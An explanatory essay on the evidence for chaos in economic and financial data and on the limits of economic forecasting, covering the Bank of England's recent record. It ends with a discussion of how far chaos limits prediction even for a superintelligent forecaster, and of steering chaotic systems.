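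To estimate the correlation dimension, economists measure the distance between every pair of states and calculate the share of pairs closer than some distance r. Halving r halves that share if the states lie along a line, quarters it if they fill a plane, and divides it by 2^d if they fill d dimensions. Economists then repeat the calculation with larger values of m, the number of successive observations in each state. The estimated dimension keeps rising for random values, which fill all m dimensions, but levels off for a simple chaotic system.

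This method needs many observations. N points make about N²/2 pairs, and a researcher needs pairs over at least a tenfold range of distances to see how the share changes. Reducing r tenfold leaves 1/10^d of the pairs, or roughly N²/10^d, ignoring the factor of 2. Once d exceeds 2 log₁₀ N, less than one pair remains. Barnett and Serletis (1998), in *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos*, give the resulting rule, due to the physicist David Ruelle, that an estimated dimension is evidence of chaos only if it is well below 2 log₁₀ N.

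For 160 quarters, or 40 years, of data, log₁₀ N is 2.2 and the bound is 4.4. Showing that an economy has a ten-dimensional attractor would take more than 100,000 points, or 25,000 years of quarterly data. The table compares the bound with some well-known estimates.

| Series | Points | Bound | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years of quarterly output | 160 | 4.4 | – |
| Weekly US share returns (Scheinkman and LeBaron, 1989) | about 1,000 | 6.0 | about 5 to 6 |
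| Daily gold and silver returns (Frank and Stengos, 1989) | about 3,000 | 7.0 | 6 to 7 |
| Ten daily sterling exchange rates (Brooks) | 5,191 | 7.4 | 4.4 to 8.6 |

The estimates for shares, gold and silver are too close to the bound to be convincing. The estimates for six of Brooks's ten currencies are above it. The lowest, for the US dollar and the Italian lira, are between 4 and 5, well below both the bound and the figures of about 10 that Brooks obtained from comparable random series.

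Even these low figures do not prove chaos. José Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron showed that a random series with calm and turbulent periods also gives an estimate that levels off. Brooks lists four studies that claimed to find chaos from the dimension alone.

A high dimension does not rule out chaos either. If real markets behave like the more complicated games that Galla and Farmer studied, their chaos has so many dimensions that no economic record is long enough for economists to distinguish it from chance.

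### What the BDS test can show

Brock, Davis Dechert and Scheinkman devised a test, known as BDS, that asks whether the values in a series are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Suppose half of all pairs of single values are closer than r. If the values are independent, a quarter of all pairs of two-value states should be that close in both values, and an eighth of all pairs of three-value states should be close in all three. Writing C₁ for the share of close single values and C_m for the share of close m-value states, the test checks whether:

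C_m = C₁^m

The test divides the difference between the two sides by its standard error. Economists reject independence if the result is above about 2 or below about −2.

Rejecting independence doesn't show chaos, because many other patterns have the same effect. Suppose share returns are random every day, but the market is calm half the time and turbulent the other half, in long spells. Two calm days have returns closer than r 90 per cent of the time, two turbulent days 30 per cent of the time, and one of each 40 per cent of the time. Overall, C₁ is:

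¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5

If returns were independent, C₂ would be 0.25. But a calm day usually follows a calm day, so C₂ is really:

¼ × 0.9² + ¼ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.4² = 0.305

The BDS test checks whether a series is independent, and LeBaron says it "is not a test for chaos". Share prices have calm and turbulent spells, and with enough data the test rejects independence in a series with such spells, even if chance alone determines whether each day's return is up or down. Changes in the economy over time, or a poorly chosen linear formula, can also cause a rejection. The test is useful for checking whether a model has left any pattern unexplained. If it does not reject independence, the series may be random, or too short to reveal a pattern.

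### Estimating the exponent

A positive Lyapunov exponent is more direct evidence of chaos, but noise can also produce one. Brooks applied the method of Wolf and colleagues, which tracks how similar stretches of a record diverge, to daily returns on the ten sterling exchange rates from 1974 to 1994, and every exponent was positive. He then made surrogate data by splitting each series into waves, shifting their timing at random and adding them back together. This keeps the linear patterns but destroys any chaos.

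The surrogates gave positive exponents of similar size, because two similar stretches of a noisy series soon diverge by chance and the method counts this as the growth of a small error. For the German mark, when each state consisted of three values, the estimate was 1.02 bits a day for the real data and 1.14 for the surrogate.

Newer methods first fit a smooth function that predicts each value from earlier ones, usually with a neural network. They then calculate the exponent from how much that function stretches small gaps. These methods allow for shocks, because the exponent describes what would happen to two nearly identical economies that received the same shocks. This partly answers the objection in *Symbol Dynamics, Information theory and Complexity of Economic time series* (2021) that exponent methods treat the economy as deterministic when it may not be. But the fitted function can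 still be wrong when the data are noisy.

With this approach Brooks found negative exponents for the mark, yen and dollar at almost every network size he tried. The estimates rose towards zero as he enlarged the networks, so the results could depend on network size. However, a standard criterion that penalises needless complexity favoured networks with only one or two inputs, which suggests that past values contain little structure. Each series took more than 50 hours of computing, so Brooks could not calculate confidence intervals.

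In 2003 Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton supplied the missing standard errors and applied their test to the output of several countries. They rejected a positive exponent in many cases, but warned that short records and noise could have influenced the result.

### The dispute over money

The best-known claim to have found chaos concerns the US money supply. In 1988 William Barnett and Ping Chen reported chaos in Divisia indexes, which weight each kind of money by how useful it is for making payments. James Ramsey, Chera Sayers and Philip Rothman concluded in 1990 that the claim was premature, and warned that small samples make estimated dimensions unreliable and often too low. Gregory DeCoster and Douglas Mitchell supported Barnett and Chen's finding in 1991. LeBaron reviewed the dispute in 1994 and considered the case for chaos weakened, though the money data still seemed to contain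 some unexplained nonlinear pattern.

Barnett later produced some of the best evidence against relying on any single result. In *Robustness of nonlinearity and chaos tests to measurement error*, Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1995) applied five tests to monetary data, and the conclusions varied with the test, the length of the record and the method of combining different kinds of money.

They then held a blind competition, described in Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1998), *A single-blind controlled competition among tests for nonlinearity and chaos*. The organisers generated a short series of 380 values and a long one of 2,000 from each of five known processes, only one of them chaotic. An expert in each test received the data without knowing which process had produced them. The tests address different questions, so the table shows how often each test gave the correct result for its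 own question.

| Test | Question | Short series, out of 5 | Long series, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent, by neural network | Is it chaotic? | 5 | 5 |
| Kaplan | Is it linear? | 5 | 5 |
| White | Is its average behaviour linear? | 4 | 4 |
| Hinich | Does it lack one kind of nonlinear pattern? | 3 | 3, and 1 unclear |
| BDS | Is it linear? | 2, and 3 unclear | 5 |

The exponent test did well, but only two of the ten series were chaotic. Both came from a simple rule with no noise, which is the easiest case. The competition shows that the test can tell simple chaos from several kinds of randomness, but not that it could find chaos in an economy that also receives shocks.

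Barnett and Serletis suggest using the tests in sequence. If the Hinich or White test finds a nonlinear pattern, researchers can use the exponent test to check whether it is chaotic. If neither does, they can use the BDS or Kaplan test to look for any remaining pattern, such as spells of high volatility.

### Business cycles and share prices

In 1988 Brock and Sayers tested US macroeconomic series and found no good evidence of chaos, but cautioned that their tests might be too weak to detect it. Murray Frank, Ramazan Gençay and Thanasis Stengos found no evidence of chaos in other countries' data. William Brock argues that a convincing claim of chaos needs a dimension that is low compared with that of similar random numbers, and an exponent that shows, when judged against a useful standard, that small differences grow. He finds the evidence of chaos in US output since the Second World War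 weak.

Macroeconomic series usually have between 100 and 800 points, according to LeBaron. Financial records are much longer. In 1989 Scheinkman and LeBaron found strong evidence of nonlinear patterns in US share returns. When they shuffled the residuals, the estimated dimension rose, as expected if the original order contained some structure. This result is consistent with chaos, but also with the calm and turbulent spells described above.

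Long records are a problem too, because an economy can change over twenty years. In the 1990s Abhay Abhyankar, Laurence Copeland and Wing Wong avoided this by using very frequent data over a few months, including 60,000 values of London's FTSE 100 index. They found nonlinear patterns but no chaos, both there and in later tests on the American, German and Japanese markets. The bound for 60,000 points is 9.6, so these results are good evidence against chaos with few dimensions.

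LeBaron gives an economic reason to expect that reliable evidence of chaos in financial markets will be hard to find. Estimating a positive Lyapunov exponent requires forecasts that are very good at first and then deteriorate. He considered a trader who knew each week only whether the pound would rise or fall against the dollar between 1974 and 1992. That trader would have earned about 1 per cent a week, or 68 per cent a year, and about 30 per cent a year after paying 0.5 per cent per trade. Reliable evidence of chaos would probably require better forecasts than these, and traders would exploit such forecasts until the pattern disappeared.

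This argument applies to the prices of things people can trade, but not to output, unemployment or trading volume. LeBaron studied volume and volatility on the New York Stock Exchange between 1962 and 1988 and found that small disturbances usually died out. When both were low, however, a disturbance could roughly double in a day. He did not consider this chaos, but it means such a market, like the weather, can be harder to forecast on some days than others.

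### Recent claims from machine learning

Some recent machine-learning papers treat a positive exponent as enough to establish chaos. *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) calculates the largest exponent for each of the main datasets used to test long-range forecasts, finds that all the exponents are positive, and concludes that all the datasets are chaotic to some degree. *Transformers Beyond Order* (2025) uses a positive exponent to confirm that a measure derived from market prices is chaotic.

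Brooks's surrogate data show why this conclusion does not follow. He randomised the exchange rates, which destroyed any chaos in them, and the exponents were still positive. A method that gives a positive answer for every dataset may be responding to the noise they all contain. Forecasting software built on these ideas may still work well, but its accuracy would be evidence of some predictable pattern rather than of chaos.

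### The balance of evidence

There is strong evidence that economic data contain nonlinear patterns, especially in financial markets, but the evidence for chaos is weak. Brooks found no study that had detected chaos with a robust method and a long record. The nearest candidates that Barnett and Serletis report are two of seven East European black-market exchange rates, those for the Russian rouble and the East German mark, from a study with fewer than 450 monthly values.

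Barnett and Serletis nevertheless think it would be wrong to rule chaos out. They argue that every shock has a cause, so unless shocks come from the supernatural or from quantum randomness, some deterministic process must lie behind the data. They also point out that a positive test would not show where the chaos came from. Bad weather affects harvests and energy use, so chaos in the atmosphere could show up in the data of an economy that is not itself chaotic.

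They are right that the tests cannot locate the source, but their first argument does not help a forecaster much. If the causes of economic shocks include the weather, wars and the decisions of millions of people, the resulting system has far too many dimensions for any test to detect, and in practice economists have to treat it as random.

The tests therefore count against the narrower idea that a few variables following fixed rules generate most economic fluctuations. If that were true, a good nonlinear model should forecast new data better than a linear one, at least for a few steps. LeBaron cites two 1993 studies that made this comparison on macroeconomic series, and in both the nonlinear methods forecast little better than the linear ones.

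## Forecasting an economy when shocks and the model matter more than chaos

If outside shocks cause most of an economy's ups and downs, forecast errors grow differently from those in weather forecasts. They are large from the first quarter, grow for a few more quarters and then level off, well before anything like exponential growth sets in.

### Errors that stop growing

Suppose growth in each quarter keeps half of the previous quarter's deviation from its long-run average and also receives a new shock:

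next deviation = ½ × this deviation + shock

The shocks are typically 1 point, so their variance is 1. An economist who knows this quarter's growth exactly still can't predict the next shock, so the error variance one quarter ahead is 1. Half of that error carries over to the second quarter, adding 0.25 to the variance, and a new shock adds another 1, for a total of 1.25. The variance rises to 1.31 in the third quarter and levels off at 1.33.

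An error in measuring current conditions halves every quarter instead of doubling. The table shows how a starting error the size of a typical shock changes over time.

| Quarters ahead | Error variance from shocks | Added by the starting error | Share of growth's variance that a perfect start makes predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.02 | 2% |
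| 4 | 1.33 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Removing all of the starting error cuts the typical forecast error from 1.12 points to 1.00 one quarter ahead, but only from 1.15 to 1.12 two quarters ahead. In a chaotic system, a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by about ten error-doubling times. Here it helps very little after two quarters, because the error comes from shocks that happen after the measurement. The best forecast for a year ahead is the long-run average.

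### How far ahead forecasts beat the average

In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) looked for the point where real forecasts stop beating that average. They used quarterly forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area between 1996 and 2016 from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. One test compared the squared forecast errors with the variance of the outcomes, and another checked whether forecasts and outcomes were positively correlated. They started with forecasts for the current quarter and moved further ahead until a test failed.

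For growth in output, the median limit across countries was 1.5 quarters by the first test and 2 by the second. For inflation it was 3 quarters by both, but the forecasts were for inflation over a whole year, so a forecast for two quarters ahead includes price rises that have already happened. Breitung and Knüppel calculate that anyone who knows the current quarter's prices should reach a limit of three quarters by arithmetic alone.

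Forecasts of Japanese inflation stayed informative at least six quarters ahead when Breitung and Knüppel included the periods around large changes in sales tax. Governments announce such changes well in advance, so forecasters could predict their effect much as climate scientists predict the response to a known rise in greenhouse gases.

The limits are approximate, because the tests can place them too early when a forecast still has a little skill. They also depend on what is being forecast. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work in which forecasts of quarterly growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of growth over a year were informative for about four quarters.

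The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with those of simpler methods. One year ahead, a formula that used only past inflation made errors about 20 per cent larger than the Bank's, but two and three years ahead the errors were the same size. The results for output growth were similar.

Forecasters can still say something useful about the distant future if they give a range. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) found that the ranges from some very simple models were reasonably well calibrated even 10 and 25 years ahead.

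### Why forecasters miss recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and counted 153 cases of a country's output falling over a year. In April of the year before, the average private forecast showed a fall in only 5 of these cases. In October of the recession year, it still showed growth in 35. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were no better.

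Some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose growth averages 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so that output falls in about 12 per cent of years, as it did in this sample. If economists can predict a quarter of the variance a year ahead, their forecasts should have a standard deviation of only 1.25 points and fall below zero in fewer than 1 per cent of years. The real forecasters predicted a fall on 13 of 1,306 occasions, or 1 per cent, and 8 of those were false alarms. Even forecasts that correctly gave the expected growth rate would look too optimistic if judged only in years that turned out to be recessions.

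A probability would have been more useful. In the same example, a forecast of 0.5 per cent growth implies about a 40 per cent chance of recession, which may be enough to justify precautions under the cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use.

But An and colleagues also found a fault that arithmetic does not explain. Forecasters revised their figures in small steps in the same direction, month after month. If they had used all the available news at once, their next revision would not have been so easy to predict. Forecasts of booms had the same fault, and were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. An and colleagues think this suggests that forecasters lacked information more than they feared predicting bad news, though they do not settle the question.

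A good year for forecasters is weak evidence of skill, because forecasts close to the average will do well in any ordinary year. In December 2025, the St. Louis Fed's *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026* judged that year's forecasts "rather accurate" so far.

Agreement among forecasters also does not show that they are right. According to *The Use of Models in Producing OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts*, year-ahead forecasts from different institutions differ little compared with the errors they all make. Together, these forecasts resemble a weather ensemble with far too little spread.

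### Measuring the present

Economic forecasts also start with initial error, because data on the present arrive late and incomplete. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. It revised the fall to 6.3 per cent in March and to 8.9 per cent in 2011. Congress and the new administration were therefore designing a stimulus package for a recession much deeper than the first figures showed.

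In the model above, a 5.1-point error in the current quarter's figure becomes an error of about 2.5 points in the next quarter's forecast, 1.3 in the one after and 0.6 in the third. Knowing the true figure would have greatly improved forecasts for early 2009 but hardly helped those for 2010.

Data revisions also make forecasts harder to score. Britain's inflation figures never change after publication, but other figures do, so the Bank of England compares its other forecasts with data that are three years old where it can. Its growth forecasts look more accurate against the first releases.

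When the Bank prepares a forecast, it has full official data only up to two quarters earlier. Its staff estimate the previous quarter and the current one from monthly statistics and business surveys, a practice called nowcasting. As in data assimilation, the more accurate source should get more weight.

Nowcasting can greatly reduce forecast errors at very short range. For growth over the year to the current quarter, the statistical and economic models the Bank tested made errors about three times as large as those in its published forecasts. The Bank attributes its smaller errors to its staff's judgement during the pandemic, when past patterns were little help.

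### When the average itself moves

A forecast that returns to the long-run average fails badly if that average changes. In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that such changes, called location shifts, cause most of the large failures in economic forecasting.

Suppose a forecaster's model assumes that growth averages 3 per cent and that half of any deviation from that average carries over to the next quarter. If average growth drops permanently to zero and the model is not updated, its forecasts will be 1.5 points too high one quarter ahead, 2.25 points too high two quarters ahead and 2.8 points too high a year ahead, because the model pulls them back towards 3 per cent. Measuring the current quarter perfectly does not remove these errors. If instead the average stays at 3 per cent and the share carried over falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the next forecast is wrong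 by only a fifth of the current deviation, and it is too high in some quarters and too low in others.

One remedy is to add the last forecast error to the next forecast. This removes the 1.5-point bias but copies last quarter's shock into the new forecast. After the shift, the correction lowers the average squared error from 3.25 to 2. If there was no shift, the correction raises it from 1 to 2. The forecaster therefore has to decide, from a few bad quarters, whether the average has moved.

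British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. When the Bank's staff reran their models with the energy prices that actually followed, those prices accounted for about half of the error. Unexpectedly high export prices in other countries explained about 1 point more under the models' usual assumptions. Roughly another 2 points were model error, because those export prices fed into British prices faster and more fully than the models assumed.

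Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets the Bank of England's interest rate, argued in *Central reservations* (2026) that nobody should fault the Bank's forecasters for failing to foresee the invasion of Ukraine. That is fair for the energy shock, but not for the forecast errors that followed. Between mid-2021 and 2025, inflation averaged nearly 2 percentage points above the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, and unexpected energy prices explain little of the gap.

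Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of these failures but also blame slow reactions. They show that forecasters can use a run of large, growing errors in the same direction to estimate how the trend has changed. A forecaster who adopted such corrections would also need to know when to drop them. According to Taylor, the Bank's inflation forecasts from 2025 erred the other way, and it repeatedly had to revise them down.

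### People who react to the forecast

An economic relationship can also change because policymakers try to use it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. Suppose output rises above normal by twice the difference between inflation and the rate people expected. While people expect 2 per cent, a year of 4 per cent inflation raises output 4 per cent above normal. An economist who saw only inflation and output might advise the government to aim for 4 per cent every year. Once people expected 4 per cent, the extra output would disappear, even though the relationship between inflation and output had fitted every past observation.

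Many central banks responded by building models of how households and firms make decisions, such as the New Keynesian models of the previous section. The idea is that people's goals change less than their habits when policy changes. But these models still need assumptions about expectations. Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer the public's questions, suggests in *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* that the Bank probably relied too much on the assumption that businesses and households would keep expecting low inflation.

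Economic forecasts can change the outcome they predict. Coroneo (2025) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that central banks use forecasts both to set policy and to manage market expectations. A recession forecast may cause a recession by leading firms to cancel investment, or prevent one by leading the central bank to cut interest rates. In its August 2021 forecast, the Bank of England assumed, in line with market expectations, that its interest rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points. Between December 2021 and September 2023 it raised the rate by 5.15 points, largely because inflation had overshot the forecast.

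A weather forecaster can compare a forecast directly with the weather that follows, because the forecast does not change the weather. People may respond to an economic forecast in ways that change the outcome, so an economist checking one first has to work out what would have happened without that response.

### From fan charts to scenarios

Central banks combine several models and adjust the results using judgement. The Bank of England uses statistical models for the first two quarters of a forecast, then a New Keynesian model called COMPASS, supplemented by more specialised models. Averaging helps cancel the models' individual errors, but not the errors they share. The average of many forecasters' predictions is also hard to beat, and over the past decade it was about as accurate as the Bank's own forecasts.

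In 1996 the Bank began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands spreading out from the central path to show how likely different outcomes are. Weather centres get such a range by running an ensemble. The Bank based its range on past forecast errors, then widened, narrowed or tilted it by judgement. This method works only while errors stay about the same size. Between 2015 and 2019 the typical error one year ahead was 0.6 points, which implies a 90 per cent range of about 1 point either side. From 2022 to 2025 the typical error was 3.7 points.

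After that failure, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all of them. Bernanke advised the Bank to drop the fan charts, place less weight on the central forecast and publish more scenarios, which show what would follow from particular assumptions. He also asked its staff to explain their large errors regularly, and the January 2026 evaluation is partly a response to that request.

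In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warns that guidance based on scenarios might make investors demand a higher return for holding British assets.

In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* replaced its central forecast with three scenarios. According to Reuters (2026), the mildest, Scenario A, assumed that energy prices would follow the path implied by futures markets, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 per cent at the end of the year. The most severe, Scenario C, used energy prices near the 95th percentile of what options traders thought possible.

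Taylor points out that each scenario changed both the size of the energy shock and the strength of its knock-on effects on wages and prices, so readers could not tell how much each contributed. He plotted all nine combinations and found that the energy shock largely determined inflation in the first year, while the knock-on effects mattered mainly in the second and third. It would therefore be hard to tell from early data which assumption about wages was right.

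The mildest scenario, A, was soon out of date. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for November 2026 put inflation in September at 3.5 per cent and expected about 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. Scenario A described what would happen if energy prices followed the futures curve, but they had kept rising, so the higher inflation does not make it a bad forecast. But because scenarios come without probabilities, nobody can score them as a weather centre scores its ensemble, and a business cannot use them to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost.

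Taylor makes a related case for the old fan chart, remarking that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". He concedes that the Bank sometimes got the chart's centre and tilt wrong and mixed statistics with ad hoc judgement. He would keep the central forecast and give the public some guidance on how likely each scenario is. That seems better where the Bank has probabilities to offer, as it did for the energy prices in scenario C. Scenarios alone suit cases where no past record can supply probabilities. By July 2026 the Bank was again publishing a central projection alongside its scenarios.

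### Whether economists should copy weather forecasters

The physicist and economist Doyne Farmer, whose work with Tobias Galla on learning in games appeared in the last section, argues for a much larger change in his 2024 book *Making Sense of Chaos*. He thinks economists should simulate the economy from the bottom up with detailed data and large computers, as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere. *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* quotes a 2009 passage in which he and Duncan Foley called for this and compared the effort to climate modelling.

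The usual tool is an agent-based model, a program in which many separate households, firms and banks each follow their own rules. A firm guesses its sales, hires workers, buys supplies and sets a price, while households earn wages and spend them. Adding up their transactions gives output and inflation, and repeating the run with different random events gives a range for each.

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built an agent-based model of Austria's economy. They set its starting state from national accounts, tables of what each industry buys from the others, the census and business records. They describe it as the first agent-based model that can compete with standard models in forecasting data it has not seen. Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020), in a draft with the same title, had made the stronger claim that it could "significantly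 outperform" standard models in the long run.

Competing with standard models is a modest achievement at long range, where those models barely beat an average. The stronger argument for detailed models is that averages can hide how an economy will react. Suppose the average household in each of two countries has savings worth three months' pay. In the first country every household has that much, while in the second half have six months' pay and half have none. If many people lose their wages for two months, spending can hold up in the first country but must fall sharply in the second. A model that contains only the average gives both countries the same forecast.

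In an abstract reproduced in The Unassuming Economist's *Forecasting economic crises*, Cars Hommes and Sebastian Poledna argue that economists usually solve standard models by approximating them with straight lines near a steady state, which removes the feedback through which a crisis grows. An agent-based model keeps that feedback.

Detailed data have also helped when forecasters already knew the shock. In May 2020 Anton Pichler, Farmer and colleagues used a model of British industries and their suppliers to predict the effect of the Covid lockdown. They forecast that output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019, and the first official estimate was 22.1 per cent. The model only had to predict how closing some industries would affect the rest, not the pandemic itself. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*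 (2024) cites this work among several cases where such models forecast at least as well as standard ones, and adds a housing market to the model of Poledna and colleagues.

Meteorologists improved their forecasts by measuring the starting state better and solving known equations in finer detail. Economists have no equivalent equations for how people decide, so a more detailed simulation may only repeat a wrong rule millions of times. If the rules describe habits, the Lucas critique applies to them as well, unless the simulated people can change their behaviour when policy changes. If shocks cause most of the forecast error, measuring the starting state better improves the forecast for only a few quarters, except where it captures slow-moving conditions such as debt, which may determine how much damage the next shock does.

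Testing is also slower, because 40 years of data for one country include only a handful of recessions. Researchers could test a model on more recessions by running it for many countries. An and colleagues found 153 recessions in 23 years by looking across countries. For each one, researchers would need detailed starting data for the country as it stood before the recession began.

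## What a more intelligent forecaster could and could not gain

Better models and more computing still leave a forecaster with an uncertain starting state. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, define a superintelligence as a mind with unlimited thinking power, memory and computing that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos limits how good even this mind could be at some skills, especially prediction.

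In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no real intellect could know the positions exactly. Instruments have finite precision, calculations contain rounding errors, and heat and quantum effects disturb the smallest scales. A more intelligent forecaster could not recover the missing precision by reasoning, and even a huge reduction in these errors would extend the forecast only a little, according to the horizon formula.

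### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out one such ceiling. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

1. They hit the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R.
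2. Reflection doubles that difference, so the two paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about three bounces, and one a million times more accurate would add only about nine bounces.

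Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, the limit set by the principle is much smaller. If an 80-gram ball takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, the initial error could be as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would add ten bounces to the forecast. Heat vibrations in the disks would reduce that gain. The limit is therefore probably nearer 20 bounces than 12, but no forecaster could remove it, however intelligent.

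The calculation assumes that after launch the ball moves on a flat, frictionless board, and that nobody touches it or measures its position again. Heninger says that a real machine, with its slope and powered bumpers, is even harder to predict. But a real machine also has flippers, and Heninger acknowledges that professional players use them to catch the ball, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the disks.

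Heninger nevertheless concludes that players who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to perform consistently well. This is the weakest step in the argument, because professionals do perform consistently well. They play in a way that rarely requires predicting a free ball beyond the calculated limit, so that limit does not cap their scores.

### Goals that do not need the forecast

Many goals do not require knowing the details that chaos makes unpredictable. An insurer can make a profit without knowing which houses will burn down, and an engineer can design a bridge for the strongest wind in a century without knowing when it will blow. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They add that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably or depend on the starting state,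 as in the 1963 Lorenz system at some levels of heating. Averages are also of little help to someone who has only one chance to act.

Even where unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve, people may be far below that limit. Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replying to earlier writers who argued that an unpredictable world limits the value of intelligence. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

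Much better measurements would extend single weather forecasts by only a few days, but MicroDuet doubled the skill of ECMWF's forecasts for weeks three and four just by correcting model error. A more intelligent forecaster could therefore gain more by correcting model errors than by trying to make up for measurements nobody can make.

Chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but does not remove it. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that people aided by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. Their evidence includes Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls their conclusion unlikely, because good rules of thumb for unpredictable situations are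 hard to find and chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence.

### Adjusting instead of predicting

Someone who can change course later needs less foresight. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied how much long-range forecasts are worth to such a person. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), contrasts such a person with a farmer, who chooses a crop once and cannot change it if the weather turns out differently than expected.

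In their model, a firm might decide in each period how much to produce. It loses money when its output X differs from the best level for that period, and also when it changes its output:

loss = ½(X − best level)² + ½α(change in X)²

The cost of a change grows with the square of its size, so one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total. This makes early warning valuable, especially when α is large. At α = 3, changes are so expensive that the firm follows less than a tenth of the variation in the best level.

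Even then, the distant future hardly affects the best plan. If the firm values each period 5 per cent less than the one before, its new output is a weighted average of last period's output and the expected best levels for this period and later ones. Last period's output gets 58 per cent of the weight, this period's expected best level gets 19 per cent, and the next period's gets about 10 per cent. All the periods ten or more steps ahead together get about 0.1 per cent.

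In a draft with the same title, Millner and Heyen (2018) ask how a decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of forecast accuracy between lead times. The decision-maker gives most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to those beyond ten, even when changes are very costly. Long-range accuracy matters less because newer forecasts correct an error about period 20 long before that period arrives. Considering each lead time separately can make long-range forecasts look more valuable, because the distant future is more uncertain.

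The model leaves out irreversible decisions and treats all errors of the same size as equally harmful. It also assumes that the decision-maker does not affect what is being forecast. Millner and Heyen therefore consider it suitable for a town adapting to climate change, but not for the world's choice of how much to emit. Warnings far in advance remain valuable when one mistake could be fatal.

### Steering a chaotic system

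A forecaster who can act on the system may be able to steer it. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that uses the unstable cycles in a chaotic attractor, which usually contains infinitely many of them. A system exactly on one of these cycles would repeat it forever, but any small error drives it away. An operator chooses a useful cycle, waits until the system passes close to it, and then repeatedly makes small changes to one setting to keep the system near it. The operator can work out these changes from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations.

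The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), shows how small adjustments can control a chaotic system. The rule leaves 0.75 unchanged, but small gaps from 0.75 double at every step, so a system at 0.753 moves to 0.744 and reaches 0.32 after seven steps. If an operator may change the 4 by up to 0.05, raising it to 4.032 when x is 0.753 makes the next value 0.7499. The change needed to return x to about 0.75 is 10.67 times the gap, so the operator can do this only when x is within 0.0047 of 0.75. That happens about once in 145 steps, and halving the permitted change doubles the wait.

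Steering still needs frequent measurements. If the operator measures x with an error of 0.0005, the next value misses 0.75 by 0.001. Measuring at every step keeps this error from building up. If the operator measures only every fourth step, the miss grows to 0.008, and correcting it would take a change of about 0.085, more than the limit allows. Measuring every third step is just enough. Halving the measurement error would allow only one more step between measurements.

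The operator also needs a short-range forecast to know what a nudge will do. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) covers systems that move as fast as the operator can measure and respond. In such systems, the operator has to calculate each nudge one or more cycles ahead.

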